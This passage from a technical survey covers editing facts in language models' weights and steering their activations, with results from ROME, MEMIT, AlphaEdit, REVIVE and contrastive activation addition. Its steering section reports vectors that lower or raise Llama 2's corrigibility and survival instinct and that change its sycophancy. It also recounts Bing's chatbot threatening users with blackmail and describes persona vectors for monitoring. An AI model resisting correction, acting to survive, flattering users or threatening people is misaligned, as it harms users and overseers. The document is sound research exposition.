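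An ordinary training step on one token therefore makes a rank-one update, but it uses the key itself as the row, without accounting for other inputs. In the worked example, this would be the update with equal shares, which disturbed ordinary keys more than ROME's did. ROME corrects the row with C⁻¹, while MEND learns from examples how to correct both the row and the column.

MEND's editing network takes the vectors u and δ and returns new versions of both, whose product is the edit. Working with the two vectors makes the task manageable, because the gradient of a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix has 100 million numbers, while the vectors have only 20,000 between them. If the edited text has several tokens, MEND adds up their rank-one updates.

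To train the editing network, Mitchell and colleagues have it make an edit. They then measure the edited model's loss on a reworded version of the question, and the KL divergence between the model's predictions on an unrelated input before and after the edit. The Adam optimizer then adjusts the editing network to reduce a weighted sum of the two, while the original model's weights stay fixed. At the start, the editing network returns its inputs unchanged, so its first edits are ordinary training steps. Training took less than a day on a single graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion weights. The trained network makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME.

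MEND's main weakness was handling many edits. In the MEMIT experiments on GPT-J, it did well with one edit, but its performance was already declining rapidly at six. Later methods handle far more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests RLEdit, which also uses a trained network, and UltraEdit, which does not, on 20,000 edits applied in 200 batches.

UltraEdit takes each matrix's input and the slope of the loss with respect to its outputs, as MEND does, and then solves a least-squares problem with a formula, as MEMIT does. Between these steps it standardises each number by subtracting its average over all the edits so far and dividing by its standard deviation. RLEdit does the same before passing the numbers to its network. When Ma and colleagues removed this step, both methods collapsed.

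*UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance for up to 2 million edits, 200 times as many as in the largest MEMIT test. Its more demanding evaluation, in which another language model judged the answers, was too expensive to run at that scale.

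## Whether edits hold, and what repeated editing damages

An edited model can pass tests of the edit and still contradict itself a sentence later. Applying many edits to the same model one after another, called sequential editing, can also destroy abilities unrelated to the edited facts. A single edit made with the ROME method has sometimes caused the same damage.

### One edit that breaks a model

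*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that some single ROME edits from CounterFact raised perplexity above 1,000 in all three models tested. Benz and colleagues later tried three edits of their own in GPT-2 XL, each with a false answer.

| Prompt and new answer | Position of the subject | Perplexity after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Sri Lanka is located to the south of": Australia | Several tokens, at the start | Almost unchanged |
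| "The capital of Germany is": Paris | One token, in the middle | Normal |
| "China is located on the continent of": Antarctica | One token, at the start | About 50 times as high |

In the two harmless cases, the denominator of ROME's formula and the size of the update were both around 10. In the China edit, both differed from that by a factor of about 1,000.

The denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, contains the subject's key twice and is always positive if both keys are the same. But *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME's official code used two kinds of key. One was averaged over runs with random texts before the subject, and the other came from the bare prompt. The two are usually similar, but if the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, the bare-prompt key comes from the first token of the text, where activations are often very unusual. (The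 super weight in Llama-7B also produces its huge activation at that token.) With a longer subject, ROME takes the key from a later token, so the problem doesn't arise.

In the earlier worked example, C⁻¹k was (0.25, 1), and its dot product with the key (1, 1) gave a denominator of 1.25. If the bare prompt instead produced the key (1, −0.24), the denominator would be 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 instead of 1.25 makes the update 125 times as large.

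Two groups independently fixed the code by making the keys consistent. Benz and colleagues confirmed that the China edit no longer broke the model after the fix. The fix also prevented collapse in Llama-2-7B, although the harmful edits there followed a different pattern that the researchers could not explain. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) calls edits that break a model "disabling edits" and reports that they do so wherever they come in a sequence. Ordinary edits cause a slower decline, which needs another explanation.

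### What an edit leaves unchanged

Because ROME's edits work in only one direction, an edited model can produce contradictory text. After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model can still complete "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower", and then generate text that places the tower in Rome.

Inferences that depend on the edited fact can also fail. To say where Mexico's president was born, a model has to identify the president as Claudia Sheinbaum, then recall that she was born in Mexico City. If it answers immediately, it has to do both in a single pass through its layers. The edit supplies the first step, but the layers that normally look up facts about a person may already have run by the time the new name appears in the residual stream.

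Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive evidence on this in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one zsRE fact at a time, restoring the original model before each edit. After a ROME edit, the model answered 80% of the edited questions correctly but only 9% of the portability questions. AlphaEdit scored 83% and 10%. When the researchers instead stored the new facts as text and put the relevant ones in the prompt, the unedited model answered 46% of the portability questions correctly, so the questions were not simply too hard for it.

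### Letting the model write its own answer

These reliability scores of about 80% are well below the near-perfect ones in many earlier papers, partly because many of those papers scored answers using teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that in teacher forcing, the tester appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once on the whole text and checks its prediction at each position in the answer.

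Suppose the name "Claudia Sheinbaum" has five tokens, the first of which is "Claudia". If the edit failed, the model would start with "Andrés" and get the first token wrong. But the test then supplies "Claudia", and the other four tokens are easy to guess for a model trained on text about Sheinbaum. The model could score 80% even though it would name the wrong president when asked.

In normal use, a model continues from its own tokens, so an early mistake affects everything after it. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this as one reason methods that change the weights aggressively often do well under teacher forcing and badly without it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares scores with and without teacher forcing while keeping the rest of the test the same. Every method scored lower when the model wrote its own answer, and the weaker methods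 lost the most, so teacher forcing overstates how well all the methods work and hides some of the differences between them.

Ren and colleagues let the ordinary models write up to 50 tokens. A second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. Its verdicts matched human judgments in 96% of 250 randomly chosen cases.

### Hundreds of edits in a row

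Ren and colleagues' paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers six models with 7 to 14 billion weights and eleven editing methods, though not every combination. The edits came from zsRE, from ELKEN (a set of events), and from a set of false claims about popular Wikipedia subjects. In the sequential tests, the researchers made one edit at a time and kept all the earlier ones. The table shows the share of edited zsRE questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly after different numbers of edits.

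| Method | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 69% |

MEND may have failed so soon because its editing network is trained to edit one particular model, and every edit changes that model slightly. MEMIT showed almost no sign of failing beforehand, and in a test that stopped at 500 edits it would have looked nearly as durable as AlphaEdit.

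These are the scores on all four tests after the full set of edits. For comparison, they include two methods that leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE stores replacement activations for particular questions, and SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) stores facts as text.

| Llama-3.1-8B, full zsRE set | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
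| ROME, MEMIT and MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

AlphaEdit scores 8.4% on locality, compared with 14.3% for the unedited model. By the researchers' definition of locality, an unedited model would score 100%, so this score must instead count answers that match the dataset's correct ones. On that measure, the model answered about two fifths fewer unrelated questions correctly after editing with AlphaEdit. In a separate check, Ren and colleagues compared the edited model's answers with the unedited model's, token by token. Only 21% were identical after a single AlphaEdit edit, and 1.3% after the full sequence. An answer fails this check even if only its wording has changed.

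AlphaEdit's results also depend heavily on the model and on how strongly the method limits the size of each update. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, its scores after the full sequence of edits were close to zero at both limits tested. With the weaker limit, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87% of the questions after single edits but only 37% after the full sequence. With a limit ten times as strong, it answered 65% after single edits and 67% after the full sequence. Someone who tuned the method on single edits would therefore have picked the weaker limit, which did worse over the full sequence.

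Events were harder than single facts. Weight-editing methods need simple statements, so Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o break each ELKEN event into several. After the full sequence of AlphaEdit edits, Llama-3.1-8B answered 14% of the questions about the events correctly, up from 7% before editing, but its score on unrelated questions fell from 57% to 20%. With SCR, it scored 53% on the event questions and 51% on the unrelated ones.

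### Keeping new facts outside the weights

SCR searches its stored facts, filters the results and adds those relevant to the question to the prompt. It had a higher average score than every weight-editing method in each of Ren and colleagues' main comparisons. However, ROME did better on single edits in Qwen3-14B, getting 68% right compared with SCR's 49%. SCR's reliability in Llama-3.1-8B also fell as it stored more facts, from 97% with ten facts to 84% with the full set.

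SCR's main drawback is that it answers more slowly, taking about 1.7 seconds per answer compared with 0.8 for AlphaEdit. Storing a fact in SCR takes almost no time, while an AlphaEdit edit took 14 seconds, but the faster answers make up for each edit after about 16 questions. A heavily used model that needs few corrections would therefore take less time overall with edited weights.

Ren and colleagues also gave the edited models SCR's stored facts. If editing had done no damage, they should have used them as well as the unedited model did. After the full sequence of edits, the AlphaEdit model scored 27% on portability, compared with 46% for the unedited model. The ROME model scored zero on everything after 100 edits, even with the right facts in its prompt. Editing had evidently damaged the models' ability to use information, as well as what they remembered.

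Putting a new fact in the prompt can also disrupt a model's reasoning. Answering where Mexico's president was born takes the same two steps whoever the president is, identifying the president and then finding that person's birthplace. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compares the steps that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes out before and after a fact changes. A new fact that conflicted with what the model had learned could stop it from following the same steps as before.

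*EngramEdit* (2026) describes a compromise: updating embeddings in a memory inside the model without changing the knowledge in the other weights. The model uses an embedding only when the text triggers its retrieval. The paper tests the method with 2,000 sequential edits on each of CounterFact and zsRE, and with multi-step questions from another dataset. The method still outperformed others on questions that needed four steps. When the model writes out its reasoning, each step can mention the next subject and so trigger retrieval of the updated fact about it.

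### Do edits distort weak directions?

Ren and colleagues have a theory of why editing weights does so much damage. They ran 100,000 prompts through a model and recorded the outputs of the down-projections. For each layer, they then found a set of perpendicular directions along which these outputs vary, from the most variable to the least. Each direction uₖ has a singular value σₖ, and with n samples, the typical size of the output along that direction is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the output by cₖ along uₖ, its relative distortion is

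Rₖ = √n|cₖ| / σₖ

For example, a shift of 0.1 gives Rₖ = 0.01 in a direction where the output is typically 10, but Rₖ = 100 where it is typically 0.001. Ren and colleagues argue that models have very weak directions like the second, where even a small edit can far exceed the typical output. If every edit pushes the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues expect the real damage to be worse, because the directions also shift as edits accumulate.

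The first part, which the paper presents as a theorem, follows directly from the definition, since dividing the same shift by a smaller number gives a larger result. The theorem does not show that the distortion matters, because a later layer may barely use a weak direction, and a shift to 100 times its normal size would then change nothing in the answer. Ren and colleagues accept that a large Rₖ does not by itself mean the model will behave differently.

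Their measurements only partly support the theory. It assumes "dimensional collapse", meaning that the outputs vary mostly along a small share of the available directions. One measure of this is effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variation. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 76% to 80% of the maximum in five of the seven layers listed, which is too high to call a collapse. It fell to 50% in layer 30 and 25% in layer 31. The smallest singular values were tiny, which fits the theory, but a few extreme directions are not enough to explain general damage.

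After a single edit with either ROME or AlphaEdit, Rₖ was above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in layers 5 to 30. ROME failed within 50 edits, but AlphaEdit kept working for hundreds, so an Rₖ above 1 can't be the point at which a model breaks. The averages are misleading too. In layer 5, the average Rₖ after an AlphaEdit edit was 339, but a single direction with a value of 1.38 million accounts for nearly all of it.

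The measurements may also largely reflect something other than the edits. In layers 10 to 30, the average size of the change was identical to two decimal places for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which is unlikely for methods that change different weights by different amounts. The average then fell from 9.00 in layer 30 to between 0.03 and 0.53 in layer 31.

Ren and colleagues used a rank correlation to check whether performance fell as Rₖ rose over a sequence of edits. This correlation is −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises.

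| Test | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.86 | −0.96 | −0.20 |
| Generalisation | −0.86 | −0.42 | 0.64 |
| Locality | −0.91 | −0.73 | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.86 | −0.81 | 0.35 |

None of AlphaEdit's correlations is statistically significant, and neither is MEMIT's for generalisation. The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit's restrictions on its updates may explain the difference. Even the strong correlations for ROME are weak evidence that distortion causes the lower scores. More edits bring both larger distortions and lower scores, so the two would be correlated even if the distortion were harmless.

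### Protecting the strong directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, study the weight matrices instead of the outputs and attribute the collapse caused by repeated editing to damage to strong directions. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each linking an input direction to an output direction with a strength given by its singular value.

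In one experiment, researchers added random changes of equal overall size to different parts of Llama-3's MLP matrices and tested the model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Changes to the strongest components sharply reduced its scores, while changes to the weakest had little or no effect. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because the researchers chose which components to change. But they gave each group of components the same total strength, so the groups with the strongest components had fewer of them. Each component in those groups therefore received a larger share of the change, which may explain part of the difference.

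Another test kept only the strongest components, whose singular values added up to at most 5% of the total, and the model retained about 63% of its original performance. However, guessing can earn a good part of the score, because several GLUE tasks have only two possible answers.

Next, they applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. The model's scores held up for about ten rounds, then fell rapidly, and had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth. By then the strongest directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones. The timing doesn't match perfectly, since the researchers' overall measure of the strong components dropped sharply only after about round 15.

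Some of Ren and colleagues' data fit this account better than their own. They measured how closely the ten strongest directions in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B matched the original ones after editing, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. With ROME, alignment was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while reliability fell from 73% to 43% to 2%. With AlphaEdit, alignment was still 0.96 after the full sequence of edits. These are directions in the outputs, not the weights, so the two papers' measurements are not quite equivalent.

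Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, filters the updates that another editing method produces:

1. Break the original weight matrix down into its rank-one components.
2. Starting with the strongest, mark components as protected until they make up a chosen share of the total strength.
3. Write the proposed update as a sum of connections from the matrix's input directions to its output directions.
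4. Delete every connection that reads from a protected input direction or writes to a protected output direction, and apply the rest.

For example, a matrix with the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) has one component of strength 10 and another of strength 1. The first makes up 91% of the total, so it is the only one protected if the chosen share is 90%. An update with the rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4) then shrinks to the rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.4). The filtered update generally won't produce exactly the value the editor wanted. AlphaEdit also restricts its updates, but it protects the directions found in a sample of old keys, whereas REVIVE needs only the weights.

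Zhang and colleagues applied 10,000 edits to Llama-3 in rounds of 100. The table shows scores on reworded CounterFact prompts, CounterFact prompts about neighbouring subjects, and the edited zsRE questions.

| Method | CounterFact, rewordings | CounterFact, neighbours | zsRE, edited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.4% | 89.7% | 35.7% |
| MEMIT | 55.0% | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6% | 62.2% | 83.5% |
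| AlphaEdit | 56.9% | 52.3% | 90.6% |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1% | 60.2% | 93.4% |

Models edited with MEMIT scored close to zero on the general language tasks after 3,000 edits, and those edited with AlphaEdit did so after 8,000. With REVIVE, the edited models kept about 86% of their original performance on average after 10,000 edits. REVIVE also limited how much the weights grew. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, a standard measure of the size of a weight matrix in one layer of GPT-J was about 200 times its original value, compared with 1.5 times with REVIVE.

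These results are a problem for the theory that distorting weak directions breaks a model, because REVIVE deliberately puts its edits in the weak directions of the weights. They do not show that the edits would do well in ordinary use. The unedited Llama-3 scores 36% on the zsRE questions here, while a closely related model scored under 3% when Ren and colleagues had it write its own answers, so the scoring here is probably much more lenient than in their test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried REVIVE under the newer, stricter tests. Even with REVIVE, roughly a third of the previously passing answers about neighbouring subjects failed after editing.

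### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives them more chances to return to the answer they gave before an edit. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to name "Hornax" as the constellation containing the star Tau Herculis. The model started with the new name, then wrote that Hornax must be the Latin name for Hercules, and finally gave the old, correct answer, Hercules.

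When the model reasons its way out of an edit, it doesn't always return to the correct answer, so a failed edit can still leave a new error. After an edit naming Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, the model started with "Dagobert", reconsidered and settled on Clovis I, an early king of the Franks. It had treated Eteocles as a Frankish prince, presumably because Dagobert is the name of a Frankish king.

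*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models that also take images. One edit was meant to make a model identify a picture of the central library of Mexico's national university as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit looked almost perfect when tested with teacher forcing, which skips the reasoning. When the model reasoned freely, it identified the building correctly and did not accept the edit. Although the edit failed, this was arguably the better result, since the edit was false and the picture contained evidence against it.

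Huang and colleagues therefore counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the reasoning relied on the new fact. In the model Vision-R1, some methods that scored nearly 100% under teacher forcing scored as low as 0% on this test. Part of the drop came from damage to the response format. After ordinary training on the new facts, LoRA, or WISE (a method that trains a separate copy of some weights), none of the model's responses had properly marked reasoning. Only 19% to 28% of the responses after ordinary training or LoRA were garbled or repetitive, so many of the others may have been readable answers that could not pass because they lacked the required reasoning.

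Supplying the new fact in the prompt preserved the format in 86% of responses, but the model did not always follow the fact. With a different picture of the same subject, this method succeeded in 57% of ordinary cases and 11% of cases where the image contradicted the edit. Huang and colleagues' system, CRANE, also retrieves facts, but they first train the model to follow them even when they conflict with an image. CRANE succeeded in 97% of their conflicting cases without further changes to the weights for each new fact.

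Defenders of weight editing can point out that a model may keep its ability to reason even when it doesn't accept every edit. Ren and colleagues tested the edited DeepSeek model on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 50.7% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% |

The unedited model averaged 53.5%, so AlphaEdit had almost no effect. On three broader sets of questions, the average fell only from 54.2% to 52.9% after 100 AlphaEdit edits, but the score on the hardest set, graduate-level science questions, fell from 28.8% to 24.8%.

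Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis and think that weight editing may still work under carefully controlled conditions or with better limits on the updates. They did not test RLEdit or UltraEdit, the newer methods that Ma and colleagues ran for 20,000 edits.

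## Activation steering

Editing a model's weights many times can ruin it, and undoing the damage takes a copy of the original file. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and instead uses added code to change the residual stream at a chosen layer from h to

h′ = h + av

Here v is the steering vector, a fixed direction with as many numbers as the stream, and a is its strength, which can be negative. Every later layer receives h′ instead of h.

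Steering and rank-one updates both add a multiple of a fixed vector to a layer's output. In a rank-one update, the multiple depends on the input, so an edit about Mexico adds little to most other texts. In steering, the user sets the multiple, and it stays the same for every input. Steering therefore suits broad traits, such as how readily a model agrees with its user, much better than single facts, such as the name of a president.

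### Finding a direction from pairs of prompts

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used way to find v: average the activations for prompts that show a trait, average those for prompts that do not, and subtract. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with closely matched pairs:

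1. Write pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question with two possible answers, A and B. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the other letter. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.
2. Run both prompts through the model and record the residual stream at the answer letter.
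3. Subtract the second recording from the first, and average the differences over all pairs. Whatever the two prompts share, such as their topic, cancels out. The difference between the letters also cancels if A is the wanted answer in about half the pairs.
4. Choose a layer by adding and subtracting the vector at each layer in turn, using questions that did not contribute to it. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect.
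5. Choose a strength that changes the behaviour without spoiling the text, and add the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

With a residual stream of two numbers and three pairs, the recordings might look like this:

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 5) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |

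The average difference, (2, 1), becomes the steering vector. If the stream at some later token is (1, 3), adding the vector at a strength of 1 changes it to (3, 4), a strength of 0.5 to (2, 3.5), and a strength of −1 to (−1, 2).

A component that reads the stream with the weights (2, 1) receives 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 without steering and 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 with a strength of 1. A component with the weights (1, −2) receives −5 in both cases, because its weights are at right angles to the steering vector v. Steering therefore directly affects only components whose weights are not at right angles to v. In a model that packs many features into the same numbers, these can include components unrelated to the intended trait.

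### What the vectors did in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues made vectors for seven behaviours. When they asked the 7-billion-weight model about eating only dessert at every meal, adding the sycophancy vector made it call this a great idea, and subtracting the vector made it recommend a balanced diet.

The table shows, for five of the seven behaviours, the average probability that the 13-billion-weight model gave to the answer matching the behaviour. Corrigibility means accepting correction or changes by developers, and myopia means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The last two columns show the results when the prompt also told the model to behave that way.

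| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Instruction only | Instruction and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 45% | 57% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Survival instinct | 28% | 35% | 63% | 52% | 78% |
| Myopia | 44% | 49% | 66% | 81% | 94% |
| Refusal | 56% | 78% | 86% | 95% | 92% |
| Sycophancy | 56% | 63% | 60% | 67% | 63% |

For the first three behaviours, the vector and the instruction together had a larger effect than either alone. Panickssery and colleagues say the method consistently steers all the behaviours they tested, but in this model, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy.

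Panickssery and colleagues also checked for general damage using MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with each question reduced to two options. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 63%, and the steered versions gave it between 57% and 65%. The researchers do not consider this a significant effect, but guessing would score 50%, so a drop from 63% to 57% removes nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

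### Features as steering directions

Contrastive activation addition requires someone to name a behaviour and write examples of it, but a sparse autoencoder can supply directions without either. Its encoder turns the residual stream into a long list of feature activations, nearly all zero. Its decoder has one direction for each feature and rebuilds the stream by multiplying each direction by that feature's activation and adding the results. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the stream accurately with few active features at a time. People or language models then label each feature from the texts in which it is active.

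To steer with a feature, one can clamp its activation to a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps. The code replaces the feature's activation z with c, decodes the altered list, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct in the original stream. Everything else cancels, which leaves

h′ = h + (c − z)d

where d is the feature's direction. If c is 10, the code adds 10d where the feature is absent but only 7d where its activation is already 3. Contrastive activation addition adds the same amount in both cases, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls one of its major limitations, because the final level of the behaviour then depends on where the model started.

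The best-known example is from May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported on features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic then offered to the public. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in Anthropic's examples it responded to text in several languages and to pictures. Anthropic increased this feature's activation and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. The model mentioned the bridge in most of its replies, even when the bridge was irrelevant. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

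The label "Golden Gate Bridge feature" may be too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that it describes only the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge.

Steering a feature can have effects that its label does not suggest. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet connected with social bias and politics. Increasing the strength of a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but it also raised its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. The researchers note that they picked features by when they were active, which may not match how they affect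 the output. Some features worked well, including one for considering multiple perspectives, which reduced age bias by 17% without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

### Persona vectors and monitoring

Laboratories have since used steering vectors to study a chatbot's character. Cases such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 declared love for users and threatened them with blackmail, prompted Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). Runjin Chen led the work, according to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, and it produced vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers compared a model's activations when it showed a trait with those when it did not (The Decoder, *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*).

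The same vector can measure a trait as well as change it. Researchers multiply each number in the residual stream by the matching number in the vector, then add the products. The sum shows how far the stream points in the vector's direction. With the vector (2, 1), a stream of (1, 3) gives 5 and a stream of (−1, 2) gives 0. Panickssery and colleagues had already found high values for their refusal vector at phrases such as "I cannot help". *Persona vectors* proposes using these sums to monitor changes in a deployed model's personality, and using the vectors to predict and control those changes.

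Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* maps the activations that go with different characters several open models can play, and finds a single direction linked to acting as a helpful, professional assistant. Measuring activations along that direction can indicate whether a model has slipped into another character.

### Steering compared with editing the weights

Someone who steers a model can change the strength of the steering or stop it between conversations, or apply a vector for only some users. Making the vector also takes little computation. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor, because they only had to run the model, without calculating gradients. Training the same model on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two processors.

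The drawback of activation steering is that it doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who copies them without the steering code gets the original model. Whoever runs the model has to apply the steering vector every time, unless they convert it into a permanent weight change. Applying the vector also requires access to the activations, which companies usually don't give to customers who pay to use their models.

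Panickssery and colleagues tested steering only on broad behaviours, so the case against using it for single facts rests mainly on how steering works. A vector that made "Claudia Sheinbaum" more likely would also do so in answers about Mexico's capital and Brazil's president, just as Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge when asked about a budget. To prevent this, the code would have to detect questions about Mexico's president and steer only then. GRACE, one of the methods Ren and colleagues compared, does something similar, but it failed on nearly all reworded questions, so detecting the right questions was evidently the hard part.

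### When steering works

Steering often fails, even for broad traits. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that a vector that works on some inputs can have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked whether the activations used to build a vector can also be used to predict how well it will work.

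Braun used 36 sets of two-option questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun used 250 pairs to calculate a vector for layer 13 of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, then tested it on 500 other questions. The main measure, steerability, is how quickly the model's preference for the matching answer rises as the steering strength increases from −1.5 to 1.5. Braun also counted the questions on which steering moved the model the wrong way.

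The vectors worked better when the individual differences pointed the same way. Braun measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the worked example, the differences (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0) have similarities of 1, 0.8 and 0.89 with their average, for a mean of 0.90. The differences (6, 1), (−2, 4) and (2, −2) also average to (2, 1), but their mean similarity is only 0.42. Both sets would give the same steering vector, but in the second set it is not close to any of the individual differences.

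Higher agreement had a statistically significant association with higher steerability and with fewer questions on which steering backfired. Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the vector. More data would not have improved the weak vectors, since about 150 pairs were enough to fix the direction in most sets. Rewriting the training prompts did not help much either, as seven kinds of prompt gave vectors with different directions but similar results.

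Part of the link with steerability may come from the size of the vectors. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and their average is shorter, so steering at the same strength changes the model's activations less. The sets that were easiest to steer also had larger differences before averaging. But a smaller change should not by itself make steering backfire on more questions, so size is unlikely to explain the whole link.

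In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the question to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 sets of questions. They compared four measures of the activations:

- signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations;
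- alignment, which is the average cosine similarity that Braun used;
- manifold capacity, which measures how easily a flat boundary can separate the two groups after the activations are squeezed into fewer dimensions;
- intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers one needs to describe the variation among the differences.

The table shows the range of each measure's correlation with steerability across the six models. An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, and a rank correlation compares only the order of the values.

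| Measure | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 |

Alignment had a slightly higher rank correlation than the signal-to-noise ratio in all six models, although Bhattarai and Alhanai call the ratio the best predictor. The two are about equally useful for deciding which of several vectors to try. Both remained good predictors after the researchers controlled for differences between layers and question sets.

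To find out why these measures work, the researchers built artificial activations from a known behaviour direction plus random amounts of other features. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the averaged difference matched the true direction. It was only weakly related to how many other features were active, and unrelated to how much the features' directions overlapped. This suggests steering fails when averaging does not recover the right direction.

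Braun's alternative explanation is that some behaviours have no single right direction because the model represents them in a more complicated way. The artificial activations cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart, because Bhattarai and Alhanai built them to contain exactly one true direction. Both studies also rely on multiple-choice questions, so neither shows whether a model steered with a promising vector can still write well.

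### Is the effect specific to the direction?

A vector for honesty might make a chatbot contradict its users more often simply because it disrupts the chatbot's habit of agreeing. Many other disturbances could then do the same. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested this with a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They compared it with 960 other directions of three kinds:

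- 320 random directions;
- 320 random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most;
- 320 averages of the original differences, each with its sign flipped at random.

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so the researchers scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount, a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11. They then measured how far each vector shifted the model's preference towards the non-sycophantic answer on 128 questions.

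The real vector shifted this preference by 4.23. The random directions shifted it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much. If reversing a direction always reversed its effect, these random shifts would average out to zero, because a random direction is as likely as its opposite. About a quarter of the real vector's apparent success could therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. Direction still clearly mattered, since none of the 640 directions of the first two kinds did as well as the real vector, and reversing the real vector shifted the preference by −3.90.

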